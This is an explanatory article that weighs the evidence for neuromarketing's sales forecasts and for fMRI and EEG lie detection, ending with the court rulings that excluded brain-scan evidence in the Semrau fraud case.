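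*How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* (Varan, Lang and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the eight vendors' results and found "no common truth among vendors". All five authors had worked on the original review. The Advertising Research Foundation's summary of the paper adds that the vendors' secrecy made it impossible to work out why the results differed. Some of the disagreement has innocent explanations. The vendors tested different people in different places, and Stipp and Woodard report that most of the differences sponsors noticed came from vendors using one word, such as "attention", for different things. That is a better defence of the vendors' measurements than of their reports, because a client who reads that an advertisement scores well on "attention" cannot tell which kind the vendor means.

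The foundation thought advertisers would be foolish to ignore neuromarketing, and recommended using it early in the creative process, as a source of ideas and alongside established methods. But the review could not establish which vendor was right about a commercial, because it did not compare the scores with sales.

### Can brain activity forecast what sells?

Academic researchers have made that comparison several times, with better results than the industry's critics might expect. In a study published in 2012, Emily Falk, Elliot Berkman and Matthew Lieberman tested three anti-smoking campaigns before they were broadcast. They scanned the brains of 31 heavy smokers who wanted to quit and asked them how effective the advertisements were, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*. Each advertisement gave a helpline number,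 and once the campaigns were on air, calls rose to between 2.8 and 32 times their level in a month without advertising. The Association for Psychological Science's *Small “Neural Focus Groups” Predict Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign Success* reports that the ranking based on the scans was correct, while the smokers' own ranking was exactly the reverse.

Three campaigns can be ranked in only six orders, so a worthless measure would get the order right one time in six. Other differences between the campaigns, such as how often the advertisements ran, could also have affected the calls. A later study, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, measured the response to anti-smoking messages in 400,000 emails. Brain activity improved on predictions from self-reports, and the best model using both accounted for 65 percent of the variation in response. The brain activity predicted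 the response to images that made a strong negative case against smoking, but not to neutral images.

In 2006 Berns and Moore's team downloaded 120 pop songs by little-known musicians and played 15-second clips to teenagers in a scanner, as part of a study of peer influence. Three years later Berns and Moore looked up the sales, which were available for 87 of the songs, and compared them with data from 27 of the teenagers. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of sales. The teenagers' own ratings had a correlation of 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

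A correlation of 0.32 means that brain activity accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in sales. With only 87 songs, both correlations are also quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 0.12 to 0.50 for brain activity and −0.10 to 0.31 for the ratings. They overlap considerably, so the study is not firm evidence that scans predict sales better than asking people does. Berns and Moore also tried to pick out hits, which they defined in one version as songs that sold at least 15,000 copies. Their model correctly identified 30 percent of the hits and 80 percent of the other songs. In the terms used for Broca's area, the model's prediction of a hit has a Bayes factor of 1.5, which is weak evidence. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* quotes the neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel as saying of the method, "I would not invest in a company based on this."

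The most direct test of whether brain data add anything came from the second phase of the foundation's project. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) used market data to estimate the advertising elasticity of 26 television commercials, meaning the percentage by which sales change when advertising increases by 1 percent. They then tried to explain the differences in elasticity using questionnaires from 186 people and five other methods, most of which they tested on separate groups of 29.

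Questionnaires were by far the best single method. The team then added each of the other methods to the questionnaires in turn and measured the change in adjusted R², the share of variation that a model explains after a penalty for each extra measure. Adding a useless measure can therefore lower adjusted R².

| Method added to questionnaires | People | Change in adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
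| Implicit association test (reaction times) | 58 | +8.0% | 0.47 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | −7.3% | 0.39 |
| EEG | 29 | −3.0% | 0.40 |
| Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 29 | −29.6% | 0.95 |
| fMRI | 29 | +59.4% | 0.01 |

Only fMRI made a significant difference, raising adjusted R² from about 0.54 to 0.86. Nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens that Berns and Moore had studied. Two teams working on different products thus found a link to the same part of the brain, which is a good reason to take the finding seriously.

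The size of the improvement is less trustworthy. The fMRI model has 19 coefficients, including separate ones for each company, and the team fitted them to only 26 commercials. A model with that many coefficients can fit the data it was built on and still predict poorly for new commercials, and the team had no new commercials to test it on. Correcting for the five such comparisons they ran raises the p-value to just over 0.05. EEG's poor result also needs a qualification, because Venkatraman and colleagues averaged each measure over the full 30 seconds, which discards EEG's precise timing.

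Researchers have since used brain scans of small groups to forecast crowdfunding results, article sharing, retail sales and box-office takings. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, asked why this works, given that a few dozen volunteers are seldom typical of a market. They argue that people's first emotional reactions are more alike than their final decisions, which also depend on memories, circumstances and personal taste. They used scans of 37 people considering crowdfunding projects to try to forecast the choices of 2,956 people online, and scans of 40 people choosing videos to try to forecast the choices of another 992.

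In the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned group's own choices explained 10 percent of the variation in the online group's choices, brain activity explained 25 percent, and the two together explained 31 percent. For the videos, the figures were under 1 percent, 22 percent and 23 percent. The forecasts from brain activity worked about equally well whether or not the online participants resembled the people in the scanner, and 20 to 25 scans seemed to be enough.

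Brain activity's advantage over behaviour was less consistent. Among the quarter of online participants most similar to the crowdfunding volunteers, choices explained 19 percent of the variation, brain activity 21 percent, and the two combined 36 percent. With the videos, a closer match did little to improve the forecasts from behaviour. More importantly for a business, the online choices correlated only weakly (0.12 and 0.24) with real market outcomes. A company could also question thousands of people online, as this team did to obtain the choices it was forecasting, instead of only the 37 people it scans. Venkatraman and colleagues came closer to a buyer's real decision, with more than six times as many questionnaires as scans, and fMRI still added something.

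### Naming the feeling

None of these forecasts depends on knowing what the brain activity means. Falk said that her team did not yet know which features of the anti-smoking advertisements the brain was responding to, but their forecast still ranked the campaigns correctly. Venkatraman and colleagues interpret activity in the ventral striatum as desire for the product. This reverse inference is reasonable, but the forecast would be just as accurate if the activity reflected enjoyment of the music, so accurate forecasts would not show that the viewers had felt desire. An advertiser who wants only the forecast may not care about the mental state.

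Many clients did care, since they had paid to learn "why consumers buy". Suppose a vendor reports that viewers felt secret unease during the fourth scene. If viewers say the same in a survey, the scan was unnecessary. If they deny it, the vendor can reply that the scan found something they are unaware of or would rather not admit. No answer from the viewers counts against the report, so the client can't tell a good vendor from a bad one.

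Partial checks do exist. Mindlab, one of the vendors in the review, first recorded each person's EEG as they looked at faces, scenes or film clips with known emotional content, then looked for the same patterns during the advertisement. This shows that the signal can distinguish those images, but, as with other decoders, the advertisement may produce a state that was not among the options. Another check is whether different measures of the same feeling agree. In Venkatraman and colleagues' data, skin conductance, a standard measure of emotional arousal, did not correlate with the other measures of arousal. This may mean that it captures a different aspect of arousal, or that the samples were too small.

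When the Advertising Research Foundation (2011) released its first findings, it announced that attention was simpler to measure than specific emotions or the intention to buy. A researcher can at least check a measure of visual attention against where people's eyes are pointing.

### Did the industry fail?

In 2020 Nielsen closed all 17 of its neuroscience laboratories outside the United States. Marketing Dive, confirming a report in *Forbes*, wrote that the company kept three laboratories at home, with one scientist for each, and cut the division's workforce by 80 percent. Nielsen had bought both NeuroFocus and Innerscope, and its division had been the world's largest provider of neuromarketing. The closures do not necessarily show that the science failed.

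The pandemic is a good explanation for the timing. Technicians can't fit electrode caps from two metres away, and *Forbes* expected Nielsen to resume the work when it was safe. The company was also preparing to split in two, and its revenue had fallen by 8 percent in the second quarter. But it was laying off only about 8 percent of its employees overall, so it cut neuromarketing far more deeply than the rest of the business. That may be because the work was unusually hard to do during a pandemic, or because Nielsen considered it expendable.

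Demand had stalled long before. In *Can Neuromarketing Get Its Groove Back?*, Genco (2013) recalled that when he joined the field in 2006, many of his colleagues expected it to take at least 30 percent of all market research spending within ten years. But in an industry survey, the share of research buyers who used neuromarketing at all had stayed at around 10 percent since 2010. Usage hardly moved even though more buyers said each year that they were considering it, and Genco suggested that they might just be being polite.

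Genco blamed cost and slowness first, then a lack of trust, which he attributed to exaggerated claims and secret methods. He also thought vendors had failed to connect their measurements to sales. He was an insider proposing a remedy, and his account is not a controlled study of why buyers stayed away, but it agrees with the reviewers' findings two years earlier. It also fits the figures from Venkatraman and colleagues, who suspected that eye tracking and EEG captured much of what questionnaires already did. A buyer has little reason to pay for laboratory tests to learn what a survey would show, and cheaper alternatives were appearing, such as reading facial expressions from video over the internet.

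Weak validity probably contributed to the closures, but they are poor evidence of it. The best forecasting results came from fMRI, which costs the most per person and which few firms sold. Only one of the eight vendors in the foundation's review used it as its main method. Nielsen's division relied on EEG, eye tracking, facial coding and bodily measures, and in the one study that compared these methods with questionnaires and sales, none of those tested added anything significant. The industry could therefore have shrunk even if the published forecasting results are sound, because it mostly sold other methods.

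Neuromarketing has not disappeared. Its trade association, the NMSBA, has published a tenth yearbook and keeps a worldwide directory of firms, though the directory doesn't show how much those firms sell or how well their products work. According to *Your brain on neuromarketing*, marketing scholars hardly used brain imaging in 2007, but academic research grew sharply over the next decade. Some of the newer work returns to the basic questions that the reviewers asked vendors in 2011. Nagel's *How Reliable Are EEG Metrics in Ad Testing?* describes a 2024 study in which Van Diepen, Boksem and Smidts showed 13 commercials to 116 people to test whether six common EEG measures give consistent results from one group of viewers to the next.

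## How accurate was brain-scan lie detection?

An advertiser has no good way to check a report that viewers felt secret unease, but researchers can test a lie detector in experiments where they know which answers are false. Firms that sold brain-scan lie detection could therefore advertise an accuracy rate, usually about 90 percent. The figure came from real experiments, but they tested an easier task than telling whether a suspect is lying.

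The polygraph, the established lie detector, records sweating, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. These are signs of anxiety, which honest people also feel when accused of a crime. Brain scanning seemed to offer a way to measure the mental work of lying instead. *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* (Meixner, 2012) describes two polygraph tests that researchers adapted to measure brain activity. In a comparison-question test, the examiner compares a person's reaction to a question about the crime with their reaction to a vaguer one that most people answer falsely, such as whether they have ever hurt anyone. In a concealed-information test, the examiner names the murder weapon among several others and looks for signs that the person recognises it.

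### Lies and truths in the scanner

In a typical fMRI experiment, researchers give volunteers something to lie about, then ask them many questions whose true answers the researchers already know. They subtract the scans for true answers from the scans for false ones to find the regions that were more active during the lies. To test a new person, they check whether those regions are more active during one set of answers than during another.

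In *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception* (2002), Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues scanned volunteers at the University of Pennsylvania as they lied about a playing card. Each volunteer opened an envelope containing a $20 bill and the five of clubs, hid it in a pocket, and could keep the money by concealing the card from a computer that would analyse their brain activity. Over 22 minutes, a screen showed 88 cards. The volunteers falsely denied having the five of clubs and truthfully denied having the two of hearts. The team recruited 23 people but analysed 18, leaving out four who moved too much and one who answered every question wrongly. On average, lying produced more activity than telling the truth in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people deal with conflicting responses, and in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. No region was more active during the truth. The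 team suggested that lying involves holding back a truthful answer that comes more naturally.

This was a difference between group averages, and an average may not describe anyone in the group. The law professor Henry Greely gave an example in *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit*, a collection of essays by Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues (2009). A group of American football kickers and linemen could average 200 pounds even if nobody in it was within 80 pounds of that weight.

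In 2005, Langleben's laboratory tried to classify individual answers as true or false, using 26 volunteers who denied having one card and admitted to having another. The software flagged 69 percent of the lies and 16 percent of the true answers as lies. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher points out in the same collection that the volunteers pressed "yes" only when they admitted to the second card, on 24 of 432 trials. They were probably watching for that card, so the software may have learned to recognise when a rare target appeared. A second team reanalysed the scans with machine learning and reached 89 percent accuracy, but a new analysis could not remove the flaw in the experiment's design.

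Andrew Kozel's group in South Carolina had volunteers "steal" either a ring or a watch, lock it away and deny taking both. The researchers built their method on 30 people, for whom it was right 93 percent of the time, and then tested it on 31 new people, for whom it was right 90 percent of the time. *Replication of Functional MRI Detection of Deception* (Kozel, Laken and colleagues, 2009) describes a repeat of the test in Dallas on a different scanner, using the brain regions chosen in 2005. The method was right about 25 of 29 people (86 percent), so the earlier result is unlikely to be due to chance. Steven Laken, one of the two people who analysed the scans, was also the chief executive of Cephos, which had licensed the method. The paper contradicts itself on whether Kozel knew which object each person had taken, but the scoring was largely automatic and Laken, who did not know, got identical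 answers.

A more serious limitation of the ring-and-watch test is that everyone had taken exactly one object, so the software only had to pick which of two denials was the lie. Random guessing would have been right half the time. The software could not classify both denials as true.

Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Functional MRI Detection of Deception After Committing a Mock Sabotage Crime*, added innocent people. They randomly assigned volunteers to one of two groups, and one group damaged and stole compact discs holding incriminating video. Only that group picked up an envelope, but everyone claimed to have done so and denied the sabotage, so the innocent also lied, though not about the crime. All the volunteers also took the ring-and-watch test. It worked for only 25 of 36, and the team reported the mock-crime results for those 25 alone. Among the people the software could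 classify, it flagged all nine of the guilty (100 percent sensitivity) and ten of the 15 innocent (33 percent specificity).

A US Justice Department summary of the work by Kozel and colleagues suggests that such a test could help to rule a suspect out, though not in. Nine guilty people are too few to support even that, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 66 to 100 percent. If the true sensitivity were at the bottom of that range, guilty people would pass as often as innocent people, about a third of the time, and passing would be no evidence of innocence. Kozel and colleagues think the specificity may have been lower because they asked fewer kinds of question to save scanning time. That is possible, but showing it would take another experiment.

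### Testing for recognition with EEG

The EEG method looks for a brain response called the P300, a rise in voltage that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person sees something rare and meaningful. According to *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection*, Emanuel Donchin and his student Lawrence Farwell introduced the test in 1990. Farwell later sold a version as "brain fingerprinting". Farwell, Richardson and colleagues (2014), in *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information*, describe three kinds of item that appear on a screen:

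- Targets are relevant details that the examiner has pointed out in advance. The person presses a special button for them, which shows how their brain responds to something they recognise.
- Irrelevant items are plausible but wrong, such as weapons that the killer did not use.
- Probes are correct details that the examiner has not pointed out, and that only someone with inside knowledge should recognise.

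The software then compares the response to the probes with the other two. The verdict is "information present" if the probe response resembles the response to the targets, and "information absent" if it resembles the response to the irrelevant items. *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP-based technique Brain Fingerprinting* (Afzali, Seren-Grace and colleagues, 2022), which reports a test of the method in New Zealand, lists a third verdict, "indeterminate". An accuracy rate for such a test means little without the share of people whose result was indeterminate.

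This design has an advantage over the fMRI comparisons because an innocent person can't tell the probes from the irrelevant items, so their brain should respond to both in the same way, however nervous they are. But the test detects memory, as *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* (2022) notes, and an innocent person may remember a murder weapon because they witnessed the crime or read about it. People can also misremember. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) cites an fMRI experiment in which brain activity was similar when people recognised a face and when they wrongly believed they had seen it before. Investigators must also find details that only the culprit would know. Langleben and Moriarty's *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (2012) reports that American polygraph examiners often consider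 this impractical, although the Japanese police mainly use this kind of test.

Farwell, Richardson and Richardson (2012), in *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses*, reported no errors in 76 tests, some about real crimes and some with a $100,000 reward for beating the test. In *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), including Farwell's former teacher Donchin, called Farwell's account of the technology's scientific standing misleading. Farwell and Richardson (2013) replied in *Brain fingerprinting* that the critics had cited no data against Farwell's hypotheses, one of which is that the right methods keep errors below 1 percent. The 76 tests cannot establish a rate that low, because a method that was wrong 2 percent of the time would still have about a one in five chance of making no mistakes in 76 tests. The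 tests also came from the method's developer, so independent results would be stronger evidence.

Researchers have also run recognition tests in fMRI scanners. A team led by Langleben (2016) asked 28 people to write down a number from 3 to 8, then deny writing it, once in a scanner and once on a polygraph. Three experts judged each set of results. At least two of the three picked the right number for 24 people from the scans and for 20 from the polygraph charts. A single guess would be right one time in six. For 17 people, a majority of each group of experts picked the same number, and that number was always right. fMRI did better by only four people, and each expert knew that every volunteer was hiding exactly one number.

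### What Cephos and No Lie MRI offered

Cephos and No Lie MRI both opened for business in 2006, according to *Functional MRI Lie Detection*. No Lie MRI used the Pennsylvania method and Cephos used Kozel's. At the time, the published evidence that fMRI could identify lies in individuals consisted of three papers based on two sets of scans. *fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) lists some of the uses No Lie MRI advertised, including fighting insurance fraud, increasing public trust in political leaders and "risk reduction in dating".

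The essays by Bizzi and colleagues quote both companies' websites. No Lie MRI put its accuracy at "over 90%", which was close to the best laboratory results, and estimated that it would reach 99 percent when the product was finished. Cephos wrote that lying activates specific parts of the brain and that "No activation is seen when telling the truth." The fMRI studies had shown only that some regions were more active during lies than during truthful answers.

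Meixner notes that both firms still offered their services in August 2012, although American courts had refused to admit scans from Cephos in two cases. France had banned the commercial use of brain imaging in 2011. In 2016 Langleben, whose research No Lie MRI had built on, described the polygraph as the only biological method of lie detection in practical use. Ten years after the two companies opened, there was apparently still little demand for fMRI lie detection.

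### How often would a flagged person be lying?

Suppose an employer gives 1,000 people a test with the error rates from the mock-crime study, and 100 of them are lying. The test flags all 100 liars and 600 of the 900 honest people, or two-thirds. Of the 700 people it flags, one in seven is lying.

The table repeats the calculation for other tests and base rates. The playing-card figures come from Langleben's 2005 experiment and apply to single answers, so their base rate is the share of answers that are lies. The polygraph figures come from a US Defense Department review that Langleben and Moriarty cite. No Lie MRI advertised only an overall accuracy, so the last two rows assume equal sensitivity and specificity.

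| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | 50% lie | 10% lie | 1% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock crime, fMRI | 100% | 33% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Playing cards, fMRI | 69% | 84% | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| Polygraph | 59% | 92% | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| No Lie MRI, as advertised | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| No Lie MRI, as forecast | 99% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 50% |

If 1 percent of people lie, even a test with the 99 percent accuracy that No Lie MRI hoped for would flag as many honest people as liars. This matters most for screening job applicants or travellers, among whom liars are probably rare. When liars are rare, the polygraph does better than either fMRI experiment because it flags fewer honest people. But the figures come from different settings, and fMRI did slightly better in the one direct comparison above.

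In the mock-crime study, a positive result has a Bayes factor of only 1.5, which means it multiplies the odds of a lie by 1.5. An investigator who already strongly suspects a lie therefore learns little from it. Berns and Moore's forecast of a hit song has the same Bayes factor.

*fMRI, not coming to a courtroom near you so soon after all* (Yarkoni, 2010) quotes Cephos's Laken as telling a court that a positive result in someone who claims to be truthful is accurate only 6 percent of the time. Given the mock-crime error rates, that would be correct if about 4 percent of the people tested were lying. Yarkoni thought the rate of lying among people accused of serious fraud was probably much higher, in which case the 6 percent figure would suggest a badly calibrated test.

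### Deception, or effort and attention?

All these error rates assume that a suspect's brain will respond to lying as the volunteers' brains did. Farah and colleagues combined 23 fMRI studies of deception and found several regions that were active during lies more often than chance would explain, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes and the front of the insula. The studies overlapped considerably, though no region appeared in nearly all of them. These regions also help people concentrate, remember things and hold back a response, and much honest thinking requires all three, as lying usually does.

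Two experiments in Farah and colleagues' review found brain activity that had been attributed to lying in people who weren't lying. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues asked people to choose a number, then showed them a series of numbers. In all three people tested, frontal and parietal regions responded more strongly to the chosen number, even when they were only watching. Matthias Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any picture appeared. The memorised items produced more activity in frontal regions and the insula, as lies had in other studies. In many deception experiments, volunteers lie about an object they have just chosen or handled, so the scans may mostly show that the object stands out to them.

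The signal also varies from person to person. Farah and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could win money by cheating. Those who tended to cheat had more activity in regions linked to self-control, both when they cheated and when they were honest. People who were usually honest did not show this pattern. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* (2018) is a study of 32 people that measured blood oxygen with near-infrared light. It reports that activity in such regions distinguished infrequent liars but not frequent ones, so the method would be of limited use to the police.

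In the most careful recent test, *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (2024), Lee, Niu and colleagues scanned 33 people playing a game in which they could lie but weren't told to. The player sees two ways to split some money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for a partner or the reverse. The partner can't see the amounts but chooses between the two splits after getting a message from the player. In one version the message is a factual claim ("Option A will earn you more money than B"), so a selfish player has to lie. In the other it is a request ("I prefer that you choose option A"), so a player can be selfish without lying.

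A classifier trained on the first version could tell a new person's average scan while lying from their average scan while honest 78.8 percent of the time. It did much worse on single choices, scoring a lie higher than an honest choice 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same classifier also distinguished selfish choices from generous ones in the version without lies, with 69.7 percent accuracy. With so few people, the gap between 78.8 and 69.7 could easily be due to chance. The classifier also could not tell deceptive choices from merely selfish ones, so much of what it had learned was not about deception.

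Lee and colleagues then trained a new classifier to detect lies while doing no better than chance on the honest version of the game. It could separate lying from selfishness. Some brain regions still carried useful information, including parts of the anterior cingulate and superior frontal cortex, where Langleben's 2002 study had also found differences. This is better evidence for a signal related to deception than the earlier experiments provided. But the method removes only what the two games have in common, so other factors, such as fear of not being believed, would need separate controls.

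### From volunteers to suspects

Most volunteers in the earlier studies lied because a researcher had asked them to. Kanwisher calls this an "instructed falsehood" and argues that it isn't deception at all. Attempts to train lie detectors for AI models face the same difficulty. The stakes were also low, at $20 in Langleben's card experiments and $50 in the Dallas replication, where everyone received the bonus whether or not they had fooled the investigator. A suspect could go to prison, and would probably be very anxious whether guilty or innocent.

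Higher stakes may change the brain's response, not just strengthen it. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (2023) reports an experiment on spontaneous lies in which activity in part of the left insula depended on whether lying put the person's reputation at risk. Farah and colleagues cite a study in which memorised lies produced less activity than unrehearsed ones in every deception-related region but one, and a guilty suspect has usually had time to rehearse. Most of the laboratory volunteers were young, healthy and well educated, but Farah and colleagues also cite a study of offenders with antisocial personality disorder, many of whom did not show the usual frontal response when they lied on instruction.

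Scanning also depends on cooperation. Kanwisher wrote that her laboratory discards the scans of one in every five to ten willing volunteers because they move too much. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) tested whether people could defeat a concealed-information test in the scanner. The test was extremely accurate with cooperative volunteers, but Farah and colleagues report that its accuracy fell sharply when volunteers used simple countermeasures. An examiner would therefore have the least reason to trust the test with people who want to beat it.

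A realistic trial would need people accused of serious crimes, some guilty and some innocent, who believed the scan could affect their case. The researchers would also have to find out independently who was lying. Kanwisher doubted that anyone could do this ethically. Yarkoni suggested scanning many real defendants and trying to predict the verdicts, though predictions that matched the verdicts would repeat any mistakes the juries made. Langleben and Moriarty were more hopeful and called for publicly funded trials at several centres, like those for medical tests.

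Farah and colleagues also wanted public funding. They opposed a general ban because a scan before a date does not need the same safeguards as the interrogation of a terrorist suspect, but they judged that fMRI was not ready for responsible real-world use. They wanted researchers first to separate deception from attention and memory, and then to test more varied people under realistic conditions, including people who try to beat the scanner. Lee and colleagues have made progress on the first task. On the second, no one has yet published an error rate for suspects whose freedom depends on the result.

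## Why did courts refuse brain-scan lie detection?

In American courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear from a scientific expert. Between 2010 and 2012, judges in three cases considered fMRI lie detection, and all of them excluded it. Some of their reasons concerned the science and would matter to anyone considering relying on the scans. Others concerned the jury's role and might apply even to a lie detector that never made a mistake.

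### Frye, Daubert and the federal rules

The older of the two main American tests for scientific evidence comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case in which the defendant wanted an expert to testify about a "deception test" based on blood pressure. In *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*, one of the three brain-scan rulings, Robert Miller (2010) quotes the theory behind the test, which is that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes conscious effort, and this effort raises blood pressure. Langleben's team suggested something similar in 2002, with brain activity in place of blood pressure.

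The court refused the evidence because the test had not yet gained enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists. Under the Frye standard, a judge asks whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method. According to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *The End of Frye-Reed* (2017), courts cited the Frye decision only five times in published opinions before the Second World War, mostly in cases about lie detectors.

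In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced Frye in federal courts. States can choose their own test, and New York and Maryland still used Frye when their judges considered brain scans. Under the Daubert standard, judges assess a method's reliability themselves, usually by considering four factors:

- whether researchers can test the method, and have done so
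- whether they have published the work in peer-reviewed journals
- how often the method is wrong, and whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

No single Daubert factor is decisive. Daubert interprets Rule 702, which allows an expert to testify only if the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Separately, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead the jury, confuse the issues or unfairly prejudice one side.

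### The scans of Lorne Semrau

Lorne Semrau was a psychologist whose two companies arranged psychiatric care in nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, of about $3 million. *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Jane Stranch, 2012), the later appeal ruling, describes the billing. In July 2003, Medicare cut its Mississippi payment for the code the psychiatrists normally used from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, one of Semrau's companies began billing there under a different code that paid $45. Semrau told his staff to use it even when the psychiatrist had circled the old one. Prosecutors also accused him of charging separately for tests of involuntary movements that should have been part of a monthly visit.

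To convict Semrau of fraud, the jury had to find that he intended to defraud. He said that the codes were confusing and that he had followed advice from the insurer's helpline. In late 2009 his lawyer asked Cephos to test whether he was telling the truth. Cephos tested him for free, though its chief executive, Steven Laken, acknowledged that the company could profit if courts began to admit such tests.

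Laken and the lawyer together wrote the questions about the charges, such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" In the scanner, a screen told Semrau whether to lie or tell the truth on each one. He also truthfully answered neutral questions, such as whether he liked to swim, as a baseline. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* explains that Cephos then compared activity in three brain regions when Semrau denied the accusations and when he was supposedly lying.

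Cephos planned two scans and ended up doing three:

| Scan | Date | Subject | Cephos's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 December 2009 | Billing codes | Not deceptive |
| 2 | 30 December 2009 | Movement tests | Deceptive |
| 3 | 12 January 2010 | Movement tests, with shorter questions | Not deceptive |

Semrau had complained of tiredness, and Laken thought this might have spoiled the second scan. Under questioning, Laken accepted that it might have affected the first scan too, because Semrau had mentioned being tired before the second began. Laken's report still concluded that Semrau's brain "indicates he is telling the truth" about both subjects.

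### Laken's accuracy figures

At a hearing in May 2010, Laken said that studies had found the method 86 to 97 percent accurate. When the prosecutor questioned him, he conceded that the figure had fallen to 71 percent in the mock-sabotage study. That figure is close to the study's result for its ring-and-watch test. The method correctly classified only 58 percent of people on the mock crime itself.

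His written report also described the favourable third result as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". This figure probably comes from the mock-crime test, in which everyone who passed was innocent, but only five people passed.

The other figure, which Yarkoni had questioned, was the 6 percent accuracy of a positive result. Accuracy that low would make the second scan easy to dismiss. At the hearing Laken interpreted the number differently, saying one study had correctly identified only 6 percent of truthful people and would have called about 19 in 20 of them liars. These are different quantities. If a test flagged every liar and 94 percent of truthful people, and half the people who took it were lying, about 52 percent of those it flagged would be liars, not 6 percent. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the prosecution, called Laken's reading of the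 figure "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

The prosecutor then asked Laken whether Semrau had answered particular questions truthfully. Laken replied that he didn't know, because the method gave only an overall result for each scan. He agreed it was "certainly possible" that Semrau had lied in some of his answers.

### Which Daubert factors the scans met

Magistrate Judge Tu Pham heard the evidence on behalf of the trial judge and explained his conclusions in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010). He accepted Laken as a qualified expert and found the first two Daubert factors met, because researchers could test the theory behind the scans, had tested it in laboratories and had published the results in peer-reviewed journals. But he noted that this research was thin. Of 13 studies reported between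 2001 and 2008, none had more than 31 participants, and only three tried to tell lies from truth in individuals.

The method failed on the third factor. Pham found the laboratory error rates unclear, and nobody knew the error rate for people facing real accusations. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50, and Laken agreed that the method's performance at Semrau's age was unknown. Real-life tests also had no established standards. Laken had his own protocol, but he appeared to have broken it by scanning Semrau again after an unfavourable result. None of the studies he cited had done this.

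Repeating a test until someone passes makes a pass much less informative. If a test catches 90 percent of liars each time and the results of repeated scans are independent, a liar allowed up to five attempts has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. Repeating the scan was sensible if fatigue really had spoiled the second one, but Laken would have needed to decide, before seeing the result, what would make a scan invalid.

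Pham also found that fMRI lie detection did not meet the fourth factor, general acceptance, and some of his best evidence came from Cephos's side. Andrew Kozel and Mark George, two of the company's scientific advisers, had written with a colleague in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection". All three gave the court statements supporting Semrau's request, but none claimed that it had since become ready.

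Cephos told customers on its website that it had "presented fMRI evidence in court". Laken knew of one such case, in South Carolina, brought after a conviction. Pham could not tell how the court had used the evidence and saw no sign that anyone had challenged it.

Pham also recommended exclusion under Rule 403. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it could not suggest questions or watch the procedure. Laken testified that an unfavourable result would never have been released, so Semrau had risked nothing. Releasing only passes is a problem for the science as well as for fairness, because a jury that sees a pass cannot tell how many other people failed, or how many times this person did.

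Pham wrote that a court might one day admit the technology after further testing, and with better standards and wider acceptance, even without a precise error rate for real cases. Laken had said that realistic studies would be difficult, but Pham pointed out that researchers could address many of the other gaps.

### The appeal

The trial judge adopted Pham's recommendation, and the jury never heard about the scans. It convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud over the billing codes, a subject on which Cephos had called him truthful at the first attempt. It acquitted him of every charge about the movement tests, on which the scans disagreed. The convictions don't show that the billing scan was wrong, because a verdict is not an independent measure of what Semrau intended. He received an 18-month prison sentence and appealed.

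In September 2012 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, unanimously upheld the conviction. The three judges asked whether the trial court had acted within its discretion, and they could consider only the evidence from the original hearing, not research published since. They decided that excluding the scans was reasonable in 2010, not that fMRI can never detect lies.

Under Rule 702, Stranch accepted Pham's distinction between the laboratory and the real world. Semrau's lawyer had accused Pham of inventing it, but Laken had made the same distinction in his own papers. Stranch also raised the harder question of whether anyone could test the method on real lies. Only Semrau knew whether his denials were honest, so nobody could check any of the three results. No research presented at the hearing showed how the brain responds when someone facing prison answers questions about events years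 earlier. Laken acknowledged that a scan could at most show what Semrau believed on the day of the test, not what he had intended when he sent the bills.

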